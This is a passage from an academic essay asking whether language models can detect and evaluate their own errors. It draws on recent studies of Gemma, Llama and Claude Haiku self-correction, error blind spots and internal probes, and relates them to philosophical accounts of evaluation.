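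So a system with fixed weights can compute an error that affects what it does next. Bielecka and Miłkowski's point that many networks can't detect discrepancies after training doesn't hold for Llama. The evidence comes from one model, though, and Demircan and colleagues don't yet know how Llama produces these signals.

It is also unclear whether the errors are Llama's own. In the remaining task, Llama predicted the moves of separate TD learners navigating a grid, and some of its features correlated at 0.75 or more with those learners' errors. Llama got no reward in this task, so it was apparently tracking how wrong another agent's estimates were rather than making errors of its own. It may treat the first task the same way, as a story about someone learning to collect points.

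### Whether language models can find their own mistakes

Rafiee and Sutton claim that language models are "not able to evaluate their own outputs without outsourcing evaluation to external signals". Researchers have tested this in several experiments by asking models to check their own answers without telling them which are right.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B to answer 7,227 trivia questions, and it answered 75.5% of them correctly. They then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. When it rejected an answer, the answer was wrong more than four times in five. After a second attempt, its accuracy rose to 79.2%.

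Rafiee and Sutton's claim is therefore false as it stands. The request to check was an external prompt, but it was the same for right and wrong answers, so it didn't indicate which were wrong. They could reply that real evaluation must come from the consequences of acting, and Gemma received no feedback on whether its answers were right. But that objection concerns how a model should acquire its evaluations, not whether it can make any.

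How much models gain from checking their answers depends on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without outside feedback. The table gives some of the results for Claude Haiku 4.5. Its last two columns are shares of all questions.

| Task | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
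| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical formulas | 75.6%, then 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 28.8%, then 31.9% | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0%, then 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Expert-level exam, multiple choice | 11.0%, then 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |

In the first task, the model had to make each variable true or false so that a whole formula came out true. Checking a solution to such a problem is easy, even when finding one is hard. For example, setting A and B to true and C to false doesn't satisfy "(A or B) and (not-A or C)", because the second part is false. The answers to the multiple-choice questions couldn't be checked this way, and the model changed about as many right answers to wrong ones as wrong answers to right ones.

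Better models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected theirs 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, perhaps because the stronger model's remaining errors are harder to fix. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) similarly reports limited gains for models already trained to reason at length. A low correction rate is poor evidence that a model can't evaluate itself, since the model may have avoided or fixed the easy mistakes before giving its first answer.

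A model may also know how to correct an error but fail to do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. If a model corrects 80% of the errors in the message but 28% of those in its reply, its "blind spot" is 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models not specially trained in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, although the word doesn't indicate what is wrong.

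Tsui wrote most of these errors into the replies, so the models hadn't made them. When errors that models had made and left uncorrected appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to recognize many of the rest. Still, the experiment shows that a model can treat a statement differently depending on whose turn it appears in. A person who spots mistakes in other people's work but not in her own has a similar problem, and we wouldn't conclude that she has no standard of correctness.

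### Written self-criticism and internal signals

A model trained on human text can write "I made a mistake" whether or not it has detected one. Revising an answer isn't good evidence that the model evaluated it, either. Stav and colleagues also tested the models on Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help another find the target words. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. If it had assessed its clues, it would presumably have kept some of the good ones.

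A model's explanation of its own mistake can be unreliable too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six leading models, reports that this explanation can be inconsistent with the model's accuracy and confidence in other sessions.

Kumaran and colleagues' best evidence of evaluation therefore comes from inside the model. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the probability it had assigned to the words of an answer didn't predict whether it later rejected that answer, as it should have if Gemma's confidence merely reflected that probability. The researchers then trained a probe on Gemma's activations at the line break just after the answer, before the request to check it. Given one wrong answer that Gemma would accept and one that it would reject, the probe correctly distinguished them about 96% of the time. The best prediction from Gemma's outputs, including its stated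 confidence, was right about 72% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The signal also seems to help Gemma detect errors. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, activations at the line break were enough to restore Gemma's ability to detect errors. Its verdicts also affected what it did next, since it changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and only 27% of those it had accepted. But when Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right less than half the time, and the probe was only slightly better than chance at predicting when the new answer would be right.

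Gemma's stated confidence reflects this signal imperfectly, and on average it differed from the model's actual accuracy by 13 percentage points. Stated confidence was even less informative in the four smaller models that Xu and colleagues tested, predicting success hardly better than guessing. Their value probe predicted success better, but question length predicted it almost as well as the probe, so the probe may partly have detected how hard a question looked.

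The signal in Gemma is closer to self-evaluation than δ is, because it assesses the answer before any outcome arrives and doesn't depend on reward. In this respect it resembles the estimate Hampton's monkey uses to decide whether to take the memory test. Kumaran and colleagues compare it to recognition, as when someone can't recall a name but knows the one she just suggested is wrong.

Yet it may not be specifically about the model itself. Gemma could also tell when answers it hadn't given were wrong, and it was better at this than at judging its own, probably because some of those answers were obviously wrong. The same process may assess any answer, whoever wrote it. Davidson would add that one can reject an answer without thinking that one had believed it. These are reasons to doubt that Gemma understands that it had been mistaken, but not to doubt that it can find its own answer wrong.

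### When a supervisor supplies the error

Buckner excluded supervised learning from his account because a teacher who supplies the right answers must already know what the network's states are about. If that also means that error signals from an outside supervisor can't be the basis for an agent's own evaluation, most language models seem to fail his test.

But he objects to where the right answer comes from, not to which program computes the error. When a model learns to predict text, the right answer is the next word. As in Buckner's autoencoder, later input corrects the prediction, and nobody has to interpret the network's states to provide the correction. Reinforcement learning on maths problems is different, because a program may compare the model's final answer with an answer key that the model never sees.

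An outside source can still train an ability that the agent later uses alone. A pupil whose teacher marked her sums may find a mistake in her own work years later, and we would credit the pupil with finding it, not the teacher. Similarly, Tsui reduced one model's blind spot by 76.0% by training it on 5,306 examples of error correction, and Gemma rejects some of its wrong answers without an answer key. So a supervisor can help an agent learn to evaluate, even though the supervisor's own marks aren't the agent's evaluations.

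A language model normally doesn't receive its training error as input, so it can't ask why its answer was wrong, as a pupil can when she sees her mark. The training program changes the model's weights, and afterwards the model answers differently but has no record of the error. Llama's points, by contrast, appeared in the text it was reading.

Buckner also requires a disposition to revise, and fixed weights limit how long a revision lasts. If Gemma rejects a wrong answer and finds the right one, it is still likely to give the wrong answer when asked the same question in a new conversation. Developers could address this by training a model on its own assessments, and Xu and colleagues cite a method for learning from internal signals without external rewards. The model would then supply the evaluation, and the training program would make the revision last. But a model that accepts 68% of its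 wrong answers, as Gemma did, would also reinforce most of its mistakes.
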